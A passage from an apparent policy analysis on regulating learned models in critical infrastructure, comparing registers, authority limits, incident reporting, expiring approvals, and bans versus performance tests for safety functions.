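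A model's authority can also grow gradually. Suppose a plant treats any change that raises the demands on a trip by no more than 10% as minor, and lets the unit's own engineers approve it. Over three years they widen the controller's range seven times, raising demands by the full 10% each time. Demands have then nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) without review by anyone outside the unit. If the plant instead compared each change with the original approval, the second would go to the assessor, because the total increase would be 21%.

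An advisory system's authority can also grow without any technical change if operators gradually stop checking its suggestions. The only sign may be a rising acceptance rate in the logs, so somebody has to review them.

The third gap is that nobody is responsible for the total risk when many companies use the same model. Suppose 20 companies each own five of the 100 battery stations from the earlier example, at 30 MW a station. Each company correctly concludes that a fault shared by its stations could remove 150 MW, which the grid can easily replace, so each approval is sound on its own. But if all 20 companies bought the same model, the fault could remove 3,000 MW.

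### Remedies and their opponents

A register of functions would partly address all three problems. For each learned function, it would record the equipment, the supplier and model version, how much authority the model has, the fallback and the date of approval. CISA and its partners already recommend that owners keep an inventory of AI components and of anything that relies on them. The AI Act requires suppliers to register high-risk infrastructure systems with national authorities.

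The argument for a shared register is that a grid operator cannot limit its exposure to a model without knowing who uses it. The main objection is security. The agencies describe asset inventories and network diagrams as highly valuable to attackers, and a national register would collect similar information in one place. A register that listed only the model, the function and the affected capacity would be less useful to an attacker and still let the operator add up the capacity that depends on each model. Another objection is the paperwork. In July the EU simplified registration for systems that their suppliers judge not to be high-risk, to reduce this burden.

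Limits on a model's authority have the widest support, since both sets of security guidance recommend them and engineers can build them into conventional equipment. Resistance is more likely to come from inside the company, because tighter limits usually reduce the savings. The best protection is to keep the people who can loosen the limits separate from those whose budget would gain.

Incident reports are most useful for rare faults. If a model has a fault that appears once in 200 years of operation at a plant, the plant's owner has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 20 years. A hundred such owners who share reports would see it about once every two years. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption. CISA and its partners encourage voluntary reports of security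 incidents.

Reports of serious incidents leave out much of what owners need to know. In the pressure controller example, the useful events are the warnings and takeovers, which harm nobody. Companies may hesitate to share these because a record of near misses could be used against them in court. Aviation has partly solved this problem by collecting such reports confidentially and protecting people who report honest mistakes. A similar scheme for plants would need a body that owners trust enough to report to, and that could tell owners when they have the same model.

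A sector-wide exposure limit would cap how much of the sector's capacity can depend on one model. None of the rules compared above sets such a limit. Grid operators are its likely supporters, because they pay for the reserves and can set conditions for connecting to the grid. The supplier with the largest share would lose sales, and some owners would have to choose a less tested model. The case for a limit is stronger on a grid than among separate waterworks, which can each rely on a simple local fallback.

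Approvals could also expire. The controller would return to conventional operation after, say, two years unless the owner had renewed the approval on fresh evidence. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend expiry for authority that one agent delegates to another, and the same idea would work for a plant's own approvals. OSHA's rule already requires companies to consider how long a change will last. Under the AI Act, by contrast, older systems can remain exempt indefinitely if their design stays the same and no public authority uses them.

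Owners fairly object that fixed expiry dates create work whether or not anything has changed. A plant with 40 learned functions, a two-year expiry and two days of work per review would spend 40 working days a year on renewals. Many would concern harmless forecasts, and reviewers who approve 19 trivial renewals may not read the twentieth carefully. It would be better to reserve expiry for closed-loop functions and anything that affects a safety function, and to review the rest when the model, the process or the supplier changes.

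### Forbidding functions or setting a performance test

A regulator could list functions that no learned system may perform, such as tripping a reactor. Or it could set the required result, such as a maximum failure rate, and let the owner choose how to achieve it. CISA's advice on language models resembles the first approach, although it is voluntary. Part 53 is closer to the second, because it allows a mix of people, automation and passive equipment if the applicant can show that the safety functions will work.

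A prohibition is easy to check because an inspector can see whether a learned system is connected to the trip. Judging the system's failure rate takes specialists, whom many regulators and most water companies lack. A prohibition also withstands commercial pressure better, since a manager cannot get it relaxed by offering a more optimistic simulation. It matters most for functions that are very rarely needed in real operation, where the result of a performance test would often depend mainly on how far the regulator trusts a simulator.

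A law that bans AI from safety functions is hard to draft. CISA and its partners use "AI" broadly to include systems that don't learn, such as the ladder logic in ordinary industrial controllers and some safety instrumented systems. A law that used this definition would ban equipment that has protected plants for decades. A ban on "language models" would be too narrow, because a supplier could use a different kind of network with the same weaknesses. The law would have to cover systems that are hard to assure because their behaviour comes from training and nobody can check it completely.

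Prohibitions also go out of date, and they can keep a worse alternative in place. If operators correctly identify a fault in 95% of cases without a learned aid and 99% with one, banning the aid reduces safety. Performance rules would allow the aid as soon as there was evidence that it worked. Suppliers of learned systems will probably prefer performance rules for this reason, as will large owners with their own safety engineers. Small owners may prefer a list of prohibited functions, because they can follow it without paying for a $1.5 million assurance programme.

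The choice between a performance test and a prohibition should depend on how quickly evidence accumulates. A demand forecast produces a result every hour, so a performance test is easy to run and a prohibition would only prevent improvement. For a function that is needed only a few times in a plant's lifetime, a prohibition is better, because a performance test would rely on a failure rate that nobody has measured. The prohibition should deny the learned system final authority over the function but still allow it to advise, so that owners can collect evidence in shadow operation. The regulator should also have to renew the list of prohibited functions every few years and publish what evidence would remove a function from it. Otherwise a prohibition based on the models of 2026 could remain in force after the reasons for it have gone.
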